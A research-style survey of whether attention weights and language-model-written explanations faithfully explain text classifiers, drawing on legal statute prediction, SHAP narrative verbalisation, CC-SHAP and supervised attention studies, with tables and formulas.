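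The favourable results therefore come from capable models answering questions with two possible answers about short descriptions, with no obvious incentive to hide their reasons. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average gain may not be enough when a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

A language model explaining BERT lacks even the small advantage that a model has when explaining itself. It can still write a useful explanation if both models would judge a review for the same reasons, which is plausible for an ordinary bad review. If BERT relies on the website's name, the language model needs evidence of that from BERT's answers to altered reviews, from attribution scores, or from being trained to read BERT's internal states.

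## What happens when both methods are applied to one task?

In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built an attention classifier and a prompted language model, both to predict which statutes apply to a court case from its facts. Each model also produces explanations for its own predictions. Their Indian dataset covers 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code, about four of which apply to each case. Their European dataset covers ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the task is to predict which of them, usually one or two, the applicant accuses a state of violating.

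Some case descriptions in both datasets name the statute, so Pawar and colleagues masked every number in the text. Otherwise a model could have scored well just by finding a statute number such as "498A".

### One attention layer over sentences

Sentence-BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence into one vector, encodes each sentence of the case separately, along with the text of each statute. Each statute has its own three attention heads. In each head, learned matrices turn the statute's vector into a 100-number query and each sentence vector into a 100-number key. The head computes attention weights from the query and keys with the usual formula, then uses the weights to average the sentence vectors themselves.

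The model joins the three averages and passes them through a hidden layer to an output layer, which predicts whether the statute applies. If it does, the explanation is the sentence with the largest weight in each head. That gives three sentences, or fewer if heads share the same top sentence. For Article 14, which prohibits discrimination, one explanation was a sentence saying that the officers who ill-treated the applicant had repeatedly mentioned his Roma origin.

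These weights are easier to interpret than those inside BERT. There is only one attention layer, and a sentence's vector contains nothing from the other sentences, so a weight on sentence 28 applies only to sentence 28. Attention also worked best as an explanation without such mixing in the experiments of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith. But the weights can't show which word in a sentence mattered, and here too a large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution to the prediction. Even the highest weight can be small. It could be as low as 0.02 in an Indian test case of average length (57 sentences).

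The statute's wording matters less than one might expect from the design. Each statute has a fixed vector and its own matrices, so after training its query is the same for every case. Training could reach a suitable query from almost any starting vector. When Pawar and colleagues replaced the statute vectors with random ones, micro-F1 (F1 calculated over all the predictions together) fell only from 0.486 to 0.463 on the Indian cases and from 0.774 to 0.741 on the European ones.

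### The attention model picks the candidates

Pawar and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for the prompted system. Neither was trained on the labelled cases. Each prompt contains the text of one statute and the facts of the case. The model must predict whether the statute applies and generate an explanation of at most two sentences. In a second version of the prompt, it first lists what the statute and the case have in common.

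Prompting the language model about all hundred statutes for each Indian case would be impractical, so the attention model selects the five most probable statutes, or three for a European case, and the language model judges them one at a time. This shortlist is the only link between the two systems. The language model can't add a statute that the attention model left out, and it doesn't see the attention weights, although a prompt could include them. It reads a summary of at most 25 sentences, which a separate program selects without considering the statute, so the sentence on which the attention model relied may be missing.

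The table gives micro-F1 scores. The Indian scores are for the same 1,000 cases.

| Model | Indian cases | European cases |
|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 0.470 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.321 | 0.564 |
| Mistral-7B, common aspects first | 0.358 | 0.620 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.403 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o mini, common aspects first | 0.405 | 0.615 |

The attention model had a large advantage because it had learned from 42,835 Indian and 9,000 European cases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023) had found that GPT-4 beat trained classifiers when training data were scarce but lost to them by 15% when data were plentiful. Pawar and colleagues also chose their language models partly for cost and hardware reasons, so the scores are weak evidence of how a stronger model would perform.

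On the European cases, GPT-4o mini with the simpler prompt accepted too many articles. It found 88.6% of the correct ones, but only 47.3% of those it accepted were correct. An average case has 1.44 correct articles, so the model must have accepted about 2.7 of the three candidates. Accepting all three without reading the case would have produced a micro-F1 of at least 0.575, not far below the model's 0.617. The prompt probably encouraged this, because under its instructions an article applies if at least one event or condition in the case resembles one in the article.

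### Two evaluations on different scales

Pawar and colleagues tested the highlighted sentences by deleting text and counting how many predictions changed. Removing the highlighted sentences changed 43.0% of the attention model's positive predictions on the Indian cases and 12.2% on the European ones. When the model was given only those sentences, 70.9% of its positive predictions on the Indian cases and 90.2% on the European ones stayed the same.

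Deletion is a cleaner test here than in BERT because the model ignores sentence order and encodes each sentence separately. Removing a sentence doesn't change the other sentences' vectors or scores, so it has the same effect as setting that sentence's weight to zero and rescaling the other weights.

But the tests had no control with random sentences. A proper control would take the same number of sentences from the same case. If three random sentences from each European case preserved 85% of the predictions, the attention model's 90.2% would be a small achievement, but it would be impressive if they preserved only 40%. A high random score is quite possible, because Article 6, the right to a fair trial, is so common that a model might predict it from almost any part of a case. Likewise, the 12.2% could be respectable if removing random sentences changed only 1% of predictions.

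Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, included a random baseline in a different test. They trained a classifier to predict alleged violations from the paragraphs it selected, about 30% of each case. A legal expert had marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases. The best version of the classifier reached 53.6% precision against those marks, compared with 35.1% for random selection. Pawar and colleagues write that neither of their datasets has reference explanations, but they could have checked plausibility on these 50 cases, which come from the same European court and concern the same kind of prediction.

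In the same experiment, the classifier still reached a micro-F1 of 0.559 when it received only the paragraphs it had *not* selected, compared with 0.728 for the whole case. Much of the evidence was evidently repeated elsewhere, which may explain why removing sentences changed so few European predictions. Pawar and colleagues explain their 12.2% the same way.

For the written explanations, Pawar and colleagues did the rating themselves. They gave 2 to a satisfactory explanation with details from the case, 1 to an acceptable one with faults such as being too generic, and 0 to one that was wrong or unclear. The averages ranged from 1.71 to 1.95. Two raters gave the same score 83.7% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

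$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_e=\frac{0.837-0.31}{1-0.31}\approx 0.76.$$

Because most explanations received a 2, the raters would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. The high averages may still be right, but the low kappa gives little confidence that the raters could tell which explanations were worse.

More seriously, they rated only explanations of correct decisions. More than half of GPT-4o mini's acceptances on the European cases were wrong, and these also came with explanations. Pawar and colleagues argue that users can discard a wrong prediction when its explanation makes no sense. Only ratings of explanations for wrong predictions could test this. Chen and colleagues found that a model will readily justify an answer it had rejected, which gives some reason to doubt that users can spot wrong predictions this way.

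| | Highlighted sentences | Written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Whose decision they concern | The attention model's | The language model's |
| What that model read | Up to 150 sentences of the case | A summary of up to 25 sentences |
| Decisions evaluated | All positive predictions, right or wrong | A sample of correct decisions, positive and negative |
| What the evaluation measured | Whether the prediction changed | Whether the raters were satisfied |

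A sufficiency of 90.2% and a rating of 1.88 out of 2 therefore can't show which method explains better. To compare the methods on plausibility, people would have to rate the highlighted sentences on the same scale. To compare them on faithfulness, someone would have to remove from the summary the facts that a written explanation cites, then prompt the language model again. Even then, the two results would be about decisions made by different models.

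Using legal experts as raters solves only part of the problem. In *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the relevant passages in 1,623 Indian cases covering seven statutes. A BERT model pre-trained on Indian legal text reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each statute) of 0.82, and the best language model, GPT-4, reached 0.75. Experts gave GPT-4's explanations 3.91 out of 4 for how well they supported its predictions, but the explanations' overlap with the marked passages was only 0.31 out of 1. In one case, GPT-4 correctly predicted rioting but pointed to a scuffle, while the experts had marked a passage about the defendant leading a group that assaulted and threatened hospital staff. Some ratings are also hard to understand. One explanation for the crime of making evidence disappear received a 4, though it mentions only a claim for 12% additional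 compensation.

### When the two models disagree

Pawar and colleagues plan to combine the advantages of both systems in future work, but they don't say how. One of their examples shows why it could help. In a case about a forged minutes book, Section 465 on forgery applies, but the similar Section 467 doesn't, because it covers only special documents such as wills. If the attention model predicted both, a language model could reject Section 467 for that reason, and a lawyer could check the reason against the statute. But in another case, the language model might reject a correct statute because the summary left out the decisive sentence.

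A sensible rule for choosing between two models when they disagree depends on which one is usually right in those cases, and overall F1 scores don't show that. *Given, When, Then, Again* (2026), a study of repeated steps in software tests, compares a trained classifier with a language model. On the 71 items where only one of them was right, the classifier was right 52 times and the language model 19 times. Always following the classifier would work better in this study than always following the language model, but a good combination could also get some of the other 19 items right.

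*Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the language model the final decision, as *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) had done. On cases from the European court, LegalBERT proposes three articles. GPT-4o checks each against the facts, then compares the ones that match and chooses among them. If two fit equally well, it follows LegalBERT's order, and if none fits, it may choose another article. The combination reached a macro-F1 of 0.832, against 0.772 for LegalBERT alone and 0.657 for GPT-4o alone.

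Without the comparison between articles, macro-F1 fell to 0.694 and accuracy from 83.2% to 28.7%. Pawar and colleagues' system does not make this comparison, which may be another reason it accepted so many candidates. The quality of the language model also mattered. When GPT-3.5 made the decision, macro-F1 was 0.687, so LegalBERT would have done better on its own.

The quality of the candidate list also limits such a system. Chi and colleagues trained LegalBERT with an extra penalty meant to keep correct articles in its top three, which raised the share of correct articles on the list from 88.8% to 92.8%. They also describe a case about a seized car in which LegalBERT and GPT-4o, working separately, both chose the right to a fair trial, while the combined system correctly chose the protection of property. A system that runs a further check only when its models disagree would have missed this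 error.

The classifier can also make most of the decisions itself and pass the language model only the cases it is likely to get wrong. In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) trained a small model to predict a BERT classifier's errors from its uncertainty and from features of the text. The task was to find sentences that report a drug's side effects. BERT's F1 was 0.911 and the language model's was 0.765. Passing the language model the 7% of sentences chosen by the small model raised F1 to 0.928, while passing it a random 7% lowered F1 to 0.903. The gain is only about five more correct answers on 500 test sentences, but it shows that a model that is worse overall can help if it receives the right cases.

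In law, it may be better for the system to give no answer than to force one. In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) trained detectors to recognise a language model's errors from the outputs of its attention or feed-forward blocks. They used the same version of Mistral-7B as Pawar and colleagues and asked it whether a European case involved any violation. Mistral's accuracy was 61.3%, below the 65.8% it would have reached by always answering "violation". With one detector, accuracy rose to 82.2% on the cases the system still answered, but the system answered only 53% of all cases and withheld 30% of Mistral's correct answers, so a lawyer would have to handle the remaining cases.

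Santra and colleagues also tried reversing the answers that a detector judged wrong, which raised accuracy to as much as 73.1% and left almost no cases unanswered. Mistral gave one-word answers in this experiment. If it had also written explanations, every reversed answer would have come with an argument for the opposite conclusion.

When a combined system overrules one of its models, that model's explanation doesn't explain the final prediction. If the system keeps the classifier's prediction, the language model's text explains an answer that the system didn't use. If it uses the language model's answer instead, the attended sentences explain only why the classifier listed the statute as a candidate. Even when the two models agree, they may have relied on different facts, so one model's explanation may not apply to the other's prediction. The system should therefore show which model produced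 the final prediction and label each explanation with the model it belongs to.

For serious conflicts, *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) lets a language model arbitrate but provides for human expert review where safety matters most. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) is stricter and accepts a classifier's diagnosis only if its confidence is high enough, the symptoms in the text support it, and the risk of a language problem is low. A similar rule for statutes would accept a prediction only if the attended sentences met the conditions in the statute's text, and send all other predictions to a lawyer. This rule would also catch some cases where both models agree on the wrong statute.

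## Can a language model turn attention scores into a written explanation?

A developer can ask a language model to explain a label assigned by BERT by including BERT's attention weights or, better, attribution scores in the prompt. Turning these numbers into a written explanation is called verbalisation.

### From weights to a sentence

For example, the BERT classifier that relies on a website's name might label the review "CineVault: a dull, tedious film" as "negative", where CineVault is the website. A program first computes a score for each token, such as the attention weight from [CLS] to that token in the last layer, averaged over heads.

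BERT may split an unusual name into pieces such as "cine", "va" and "ult", so the program has to merge their scores. Suppose the pieces score 0.20, 0.15 and 0.22, and "dull" scores 0.24. Adding the scores gives the name 0.57 and ranks it first, while averaging them gives it 0.19 and ranks "dull" first. Adding makes more sense for attention weights, because each one is a share of the same total, but it favours words that BERT splits into many pieces.

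The program then keeps the highest-scoring words and puts them into a prompt with the review and the label. This invented prompt follows the usual pattern:

> A classifier labelled the film review "CineVault: a dull, tedious film" as negative. The number after each word is its attention weight. Use these numbers to explain the label in one sentence.
>
> CineVault (0.57), dull (0.24), tedious (0.08)

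A language model could answer in either of these ways, which are also invented:

| | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Reports the scores | The classifier gave the site's name, "CineVault", more than twice as much attention as "dull", and gave "tedious" very little. |
| Invents a reason | The reviewer found the film slow and uninspired, and such strong criticism led the classifier to a negative label. |

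Many readers would probably prefer the invented reason, although it leaves out the word with the highest score and would fit any other set of scores equally well. The other answer is accurate about the scores but has all the faults of raw attention, including that it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the predicted class.

### Heat maps in words

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, tested this kind of prompt on BERT classifiers for film reviews (IMDb) and news (AG News). The scores came from integrated gradients, not attention. GPT-3.5 received the whole text with a score in brackets after each word, along with BERT's label. They compared its explanations with heat maps and with sentences from a program that inserted the top-scoring words into templates.

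Ten people with a background in computational linguistics saw each text with one kind of explanation. They guessed BERT's label and rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanation had helped.

| Explanation | IMDb: correct guesses | IMDb: helpfulness | AG News: correct guesses | AG News: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 90.8% | 4.73 | 79.8% | 5.26 |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 79.5% | 4.65 |
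| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 77.6% | 5.63 |

GPT-3.5's explanations received the highest ratings on both datasets, but on AG News they led to the fewest correct guesses. The good result on IMDb is hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 had access to BERT's label. Feldhus and colleagues removed the label and similar words from its explanations, but a phrase such as "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects of the movie" still reveals the label, so people can guess it without learning anything about how BERT reached it.

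GPT-3.5 also made mistakes about the scores. For one news article, it named "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest scores. In its explanation for a film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It interpreted negative scores correctly for all the news articles but for only 72.5% of the film reviews, where it often confused a negative score with negative sentiment. For 11 of the 20 film reviews that BERT had misclassified, GPT-3.5 suggested that the classification might be wrong. The prompt didn't contain the correct label, so GPT-3.5 must have assessed the sentiment itself.

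In an automatic version of the test, another language model, T5, had to reproduce BERT's label from the explanation alone. On IMDb, it succeeded 94.3% of the time with templates and 81.3% with GPT-3.5's explanations. On AG News, the figures were 91.9% and 69.2%. Feldhus and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3.5's explanations are less faithful. However, the templates were probably tested on a larger and easier set of texts. GPT-3.5's figures correspond to 65 of 80 and 83 of 120 texts, the same totals as in the human study, which deliberately included many of BERT's errors. The template figures don't correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 80 or 120.

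### How accurately do newer models report scores?

Most later work turns SHAP scores into text for classifiers of tabular data, such as loan applications. SHAP scores have signs and a table has few features, so the text is easier to check against the scores. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) automated this check in *How good is my story?*. A language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished narrative, and a program compares them with the SHAP table.

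*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used the same approach on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law-school admission. Five language models explained the three most important features of each decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of a feature's effect right 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4% and GPT-4o mini 71.2%.

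In 86% of the errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the rejection. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it expected more experience to be better. More women than men had this much experience, so GPT-4o mini correctly identified whether the most important feature helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

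Models also made up reasons when the scores contained none. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three top features had pushed the prediction towards passing. In these cases, two of the models described strengths as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

The best models now rarely make such mistakes, and a program can correct many of the rest. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 narratives and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise any that didn't match the SHAP table. The number with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. When another agent also gave feedback to make the text smoother, the narratives ranked the features less accurately on four of the five datasets.

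If the scores were raw attention weights, these checks would miss the most common error, which is misstating whether a word counted for or against the label. Attention weights have no sign, so the language model has to infer the direction, and the checks have nothing to compare it with.

### Does fluent text add anything?

Written narratives can be easier to use than scores. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP scores. The factors mentioned in the narratives accounted for 94.2% of the total SHAP attribution. But a narrative can mention a factor and still describe its effect incorrectly, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) argues that such narratives encourage trust more than they improve decisions.

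*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) separated an explanation's information from its fluent wording. Hong and Roth scored the sentences and words of a passage by removing them and recording how a language model's answer to a question changed. They put the top result into a fixed template or had GPT-4o mini rewrite it as one fluent sentence. GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table gives the range of improvements in exact predictions for three small language models.

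| Explanation | Improvement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Template with the top sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Template with the top word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's own explanation after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's own step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The fluent sentences were much less useful than the plain template that quoted the top sentence. Single words hardly helped, which is a reason to doubt any pipeline that passes on only the top words. But single words may help more in sentiment classification, where a word like "dull" is informative by itself.

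### Attention as the source

Few systems put attention weights into words. *Quality Without Usefulness* lists six recent systems that turn attributions into prose, and all use SHAP. Hong and Roth left out attention partly because researchers still dispute whether it explains anything. Pawar and colleagues used both attention weights and a language model in their statute system but never put the weights into the model's prompt.

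The closest example is CLUE, which Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*. A language model checks a claim against two pieces of evidence and explains its uncertainty. CLUE selects the last-layer attention head that matters most to the answer. It averages the attention between two tokens in both directions, groups strongly connected tokens into pairs of phrases, and has GPT-4o label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. It then includes the three highest-scoring pairs in the prompt for the explanation.

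Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the input and measuring the correlation between the change in the model's uncertainty and whether its explanation mentioned the inserted word. For Qwen2.5 14B on one dataset, the correlation was −0.080 with an ordinary prompt and 0.089 with the phrase pairs. It rose to 0.102 when CLUE also steered attention towards those phrases by reducing the weights on all other tokens in 100 heads.

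Attention evidently helped, but a correlation of 0.1 is weak. On average, the explanations mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs in the prompt. The steered version was more faithful but less plausible than the unsteered one. Steering continues while the model generates its verdict, so it may improve the match partly by changing the model being explained.

CLUE also differs from the BERT pipeline in that the same language model makes the decision and explains it. If a separate language model explained BERT's decision, the attention weights in its prompt would be the only link between its explanation and BERT's computation.

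### Would the explanation be the same without the scores?

A language model that receives the review and the label can write a convincing explanation without using the attention scores. GPT-4 did well in Lu and Ma's deletion test without seeing any scores, so an explanation that passes such a test may still not depend on the attention scores in the prompt.

To find out, a researcher can keep the review, the label and the instructions the same and change only the scores:

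| Scores in the prompt | What the comparison would reveal | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | How often the language model names the important words by guessing | Sun and colleagues compared CLUE with a prompt without phrase pairs |
| The same scores, shuffled among the words | Whether the text depends on which word has which score | Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled and reversed SHAP scores for tabular data |
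| Scores from another classifier | Whether the text describes this classifier or any competent one | Hong and Roth exchanged written reasoning between models, but not scores |

Suppose the explanation names the word with the highest weight in 80% of reviews when the prompt contains the real scores, and in 70% when it contains no scores. The scores then account for only 10 percentage points, so reporting only the 80% would be misleading. The comparison is most informative for reviews in which that word is hard to guess, such as the one from CineVault.

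Shuffling can produce strange scores, such as 0.57 for "a", which the language model may disregard. Scores from another classifier look more natural. A classifier trained on reviews without site names would probably give "CineVault" little weight and "dull" a lot. If the explanation stays the same when this classifier's scores replace the original ones, the explanation isn't specific to the original classifier. This test needs reviews on which the two classifiers' scores differ, because both may give "dull" a lot of weight in an ordinary bad review.

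Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues came closest to the shuffling test. They reversed the order of the four most important features and flipped their signs, so that scoring goals, for example, seemed to lower a football team's chance of having the man of the match. If the narratives had followed the false tables as closely as the true ones, about 4% of the signs in them would have matched the original scores. The actual share was 15–31%, depending on the language model. The models seem to have corrected some implausible claims.

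But most directions matched the false scores, so the scores clearly influenced the text. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random in 60 other prompts, none of the narratives matched the original table in both order and direction. This is encouraging for putting scores into words, although for the reversed tables the language model was explicitly asked to give each feature's rank and direction. With true scores and a shorter prompt with less detailed instructions, the accuracy of the directions fell from 96–99% to 77–92%. The language model has even more freedom when it is only asked why a classifier chose "negative".

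Hong and Roth's exchange of reasoning between models gives a less favourable result. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the task rather than about Llama. An explanation of BERT could likewise improve predictions of BERT's answers mostly by giving information about the task.

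None of these experiments gave a language model the attention weights of a separate text classifier, so the evidence doesn't show how much those weights would affect the explanation.

### True to the scores and true to the model

An explanation made from scores must describe them accurately, and the scores themselves must be faithful to the model. Feldhus and colleagues call the first requirement "explainer-faithfulness". They treat the scores as given, and He and Martens likewise assume that the SHAP table is fully faithful to the classifier. This assumption is convenient for comparing language models but would be a poor one for raw attention.

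Suppose the text is true to the scores in 90% of cases and the scores are true to the model in 60%. Among 100 explanations, 10 then misreport their scores and 40 use misleading scores. If all 10 misreported cases are among the 40, then 60 explanations meet both requirements. If none of them are, only 50 do. In general, with t for the share of texts true to the scores and s for the share of scores true to the model,

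$$\max(0,\;t+s-1)\;\le\;\text{share that meets both}\;\le\;\min(t,s).$$

If the two kinds of error were independent, the share would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. This calculation treats each requirement as either met or not met, although faithfulness is a matter of degree.

Better writing can't correct scores that misrepresent the model. He and Martens raised the share of accurate narratives from 70% to 97%. If the underlying scores were faithful to the model in 60% of cases, the share of explanations with both accurate text and faithful scores would change from 30–60% to 57–60%. Raising the share of faithful scores from 60% to 90%, with 90% of the texts accurate, would increase it to 80–90%. A developer with a capable language model should therefore spend most of their effort on better scores, such as those from CP-LRP or gradient-weighted attention.

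The two errors can also cancel out. If attention wrongly ranks "film" first but the language model writes about "dull" instead, the explanation may be right about BERT by accident. Similarly, when the tables were reversed, the language models' "corrected" directions matched the original SHAP scores. But the same tendency to "correct" scores made GPT-4o mini misreport true scores about work experience. A reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell which of these happened.

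### Comparing what shaped the answer and the explanation

Another approach is to let the language model write freely and then check the text against the model's internal attributions. Parcalabescu and Frank did this with CC-SHAP, a measure for language models that explain their own answers. It compares how much each input token contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation.

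The method estimates each input token's Shapley value for the answer and for every token of the explanation. With $\phi_j^t$ for input token j's contribution to output token t, it divides each contribution by the total of their absolute values and averages over the T tokens of the output:

$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t$$

This gives one list of contributions for the answer, $c^{P}$, and one for the explanation, $c^{E}$. CC-SHAP is the cosine between them, which ranges from −1 to 1:

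$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{c^{P}\cdot c^{E}}{\|c^{P}\|\,\|c^{E}\|}$$

Suppose "CineVault", "dull" and "film" contributed 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a language model's label. If they contributed 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to its explanation, CC-SHAP, the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, is 0.98. If they contributed 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, it is 0.58. A score of 0.58 may suggest fair agreement, although the most important word has changed from "CineVault" to "dull". When all the contributions are positive, as attention weights always are, the cosine can't fall below zero, so an attention-based version of CC-SHAP would need a different standard for what counts as high.

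Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, from GPT-2 to the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, on five tasks with 100 examples each. Most scores were close to zero. On three of the tasks, the averages for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.25. Models trained for chat usually scored higher than their base versions, but larger models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The calculation took about four minutes per example.

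A low score doesn't necessarily mean an explanation is false. Many of the explanation's tokens are there for grammar or style, and the average gives their contributions the same weight as those of the tokens that state the reason. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) computes attributions for the whole output at once and leaves out input tokens such as punctuation, which should reduce this noise.

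A high score is also limited evidence of faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank regard similar contributions as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency. CC-SHAP shows whether the same words influenced both outputs, but not whether the explanation describes their influence correctly. "CineVault" could strongly affect the wording of an explanation that never mentions the site. An explanation could also depend on "dull" and still misstate that word's effect.

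If BERT makes the prediction and a language model explains it, the two lists of contributions come from different models. High agreement would show that both relied on similar words, which is likely for any plainly negative review. To link the explanation to BERT, a researcher would have to change BERT's scores in the prompt and check whether the explanation changes too.

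## Can rationales written by a language model train a better reading of attention?

A language model can also help earlier, by marking the words that justify the label in thousands of training texts. A developer can then train the classifier to attend to those words, or leave the classifier unchanged and train a small second network to predict them from the classifier's attention weights.

### Training attention to match rationales

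Supervised attention adds a second term to the classifier's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises attention that differs from the rationale, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, use the mean squared difference over the n tokens of a text:

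$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-r_i)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention from [CLS] to token i, and $r_i$ is 1 if token i is marked and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone marks both adjectives in "a dull tedious film". Attention weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.325. The best possible weights, 0.5 on each adjective, still give a loss of 0.125, because weights that sum to 1 can't both be 1.

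In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training the scores that go into the softmax. They pass each score through a sigmoid, so the score of every marked word can approach 1. They compare training on human rationales with two methods that don't need them. The regularised version penalises attention that spreads over many words. The semi-supervised version replaces the human marks with a rule that favours certain nouns, verbs and adjectives.

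They tested all three methods on an LSTM with one attention layer, using restaurant reviews, social media posts that may contain hate speech, and e-SNLI. Human rationales and regularisation made the attention more plausible on all three datasets, while the rule had little effect on the posts. Regularisation was the riskiest method, because a slightly larger λ could leave nearly all the attention on one word. On e-SNLI, F1 fell from 0.815 to about 0.793 with regularisation at λ = 0.06. Human rationales also reduced performance on e-SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues blame the annotation instructions, under which, for example, annotators didn't highlight words shared by the two sentences.

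On the restaurant reviews, attention trained with the rule became about as plausible as the rule itself and then stopped improving. Attention trained on a language model's rationales would probably level off in the same way, at about the plausibility of the rationales. Depth was a bigger obstacle than the training signal, since attention became less plausible with three or five LSTM layers under every method. Nguyen and colleagues therefore doubt that deep transformers can produce plausible attention.

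Eilertsen and colleagues nevertheless got a large improvement from BERT by training a single head in its eighth layer. They used HateXplain, a dataset in which people labelled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal and marked the relevant words.

| | Ordinary BERT | BERT with supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, macro-F1 | 0.674 | 0.682 |
| Match with human marks after a cut-off (IoU F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
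| Match with human marks as a ranking (AUPRC) | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

IoU F1, which counts a match only when the highlighted and human-marked words overlap by more than half of their combined total, quadrupled. The ranking of the words did not get closer to the human marks. Faithfulness results were mixed, since the highlighted words alone supported the prediction better than before, but removing them lowered the model's confidence slightly less.

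Results like these also depend on which deletion test a researcher uses. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on Portuguese comments that two experts had annotated. Changing the target to every word either expert had marked lowered comprehensiveness from 0.454 to 0.259. In a softer version of the test, which perturbs words according to their attention weights instead of removing a fixed set, the same change raised the score from 0.430 to 0.539.

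Supervised attention doesn't reliably make classifiers more accurate either. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested it on four transformers and 14 tasks, and each model's average performance improved on only six to eight of the tasks. But supervised attention raised BERT's F1 by 14% when the task was to recognise arguments about topics that were not in its training data.

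### Does the classifier rely on the marked words?

A classifier can reduce the attention loss by basing its predictions on the marked words, or by moving its attention to them while still using other words through routes that the loss doesn't cover. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tried to distinguish these cases by explaining the trained classifier with methods not used in its training.

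The model is a version of RoBERTa trained on the SST-2 film reviews. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a human-marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50 is chance. DecompX, like ALTI, traces each token's contribution forwards through the layers.

| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Last-layer attention trained on rationales | Rollout forced to match rationales |
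|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

Training the last layer's attention greatly changed the heat map but left most of the other explanations almost unchanged. Attention in the lower layers didn't move towards the marked words either. The classifier had apparently learned to attend to the rationales' words in its last layer without relying on them much more than before.

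Forcing rollout to match the rationales changed every explanation, because rollout includes the attention in all layers. It also lowered the classifier's F1 from 93.0 to 90.8 on SST-2 and from 91.0 to 89.6 on a separate set of film reviews. Training only the last layer had raised F1 on those reviews to 93.1, so that improvement probably did not come from greater reliance on the marked words.

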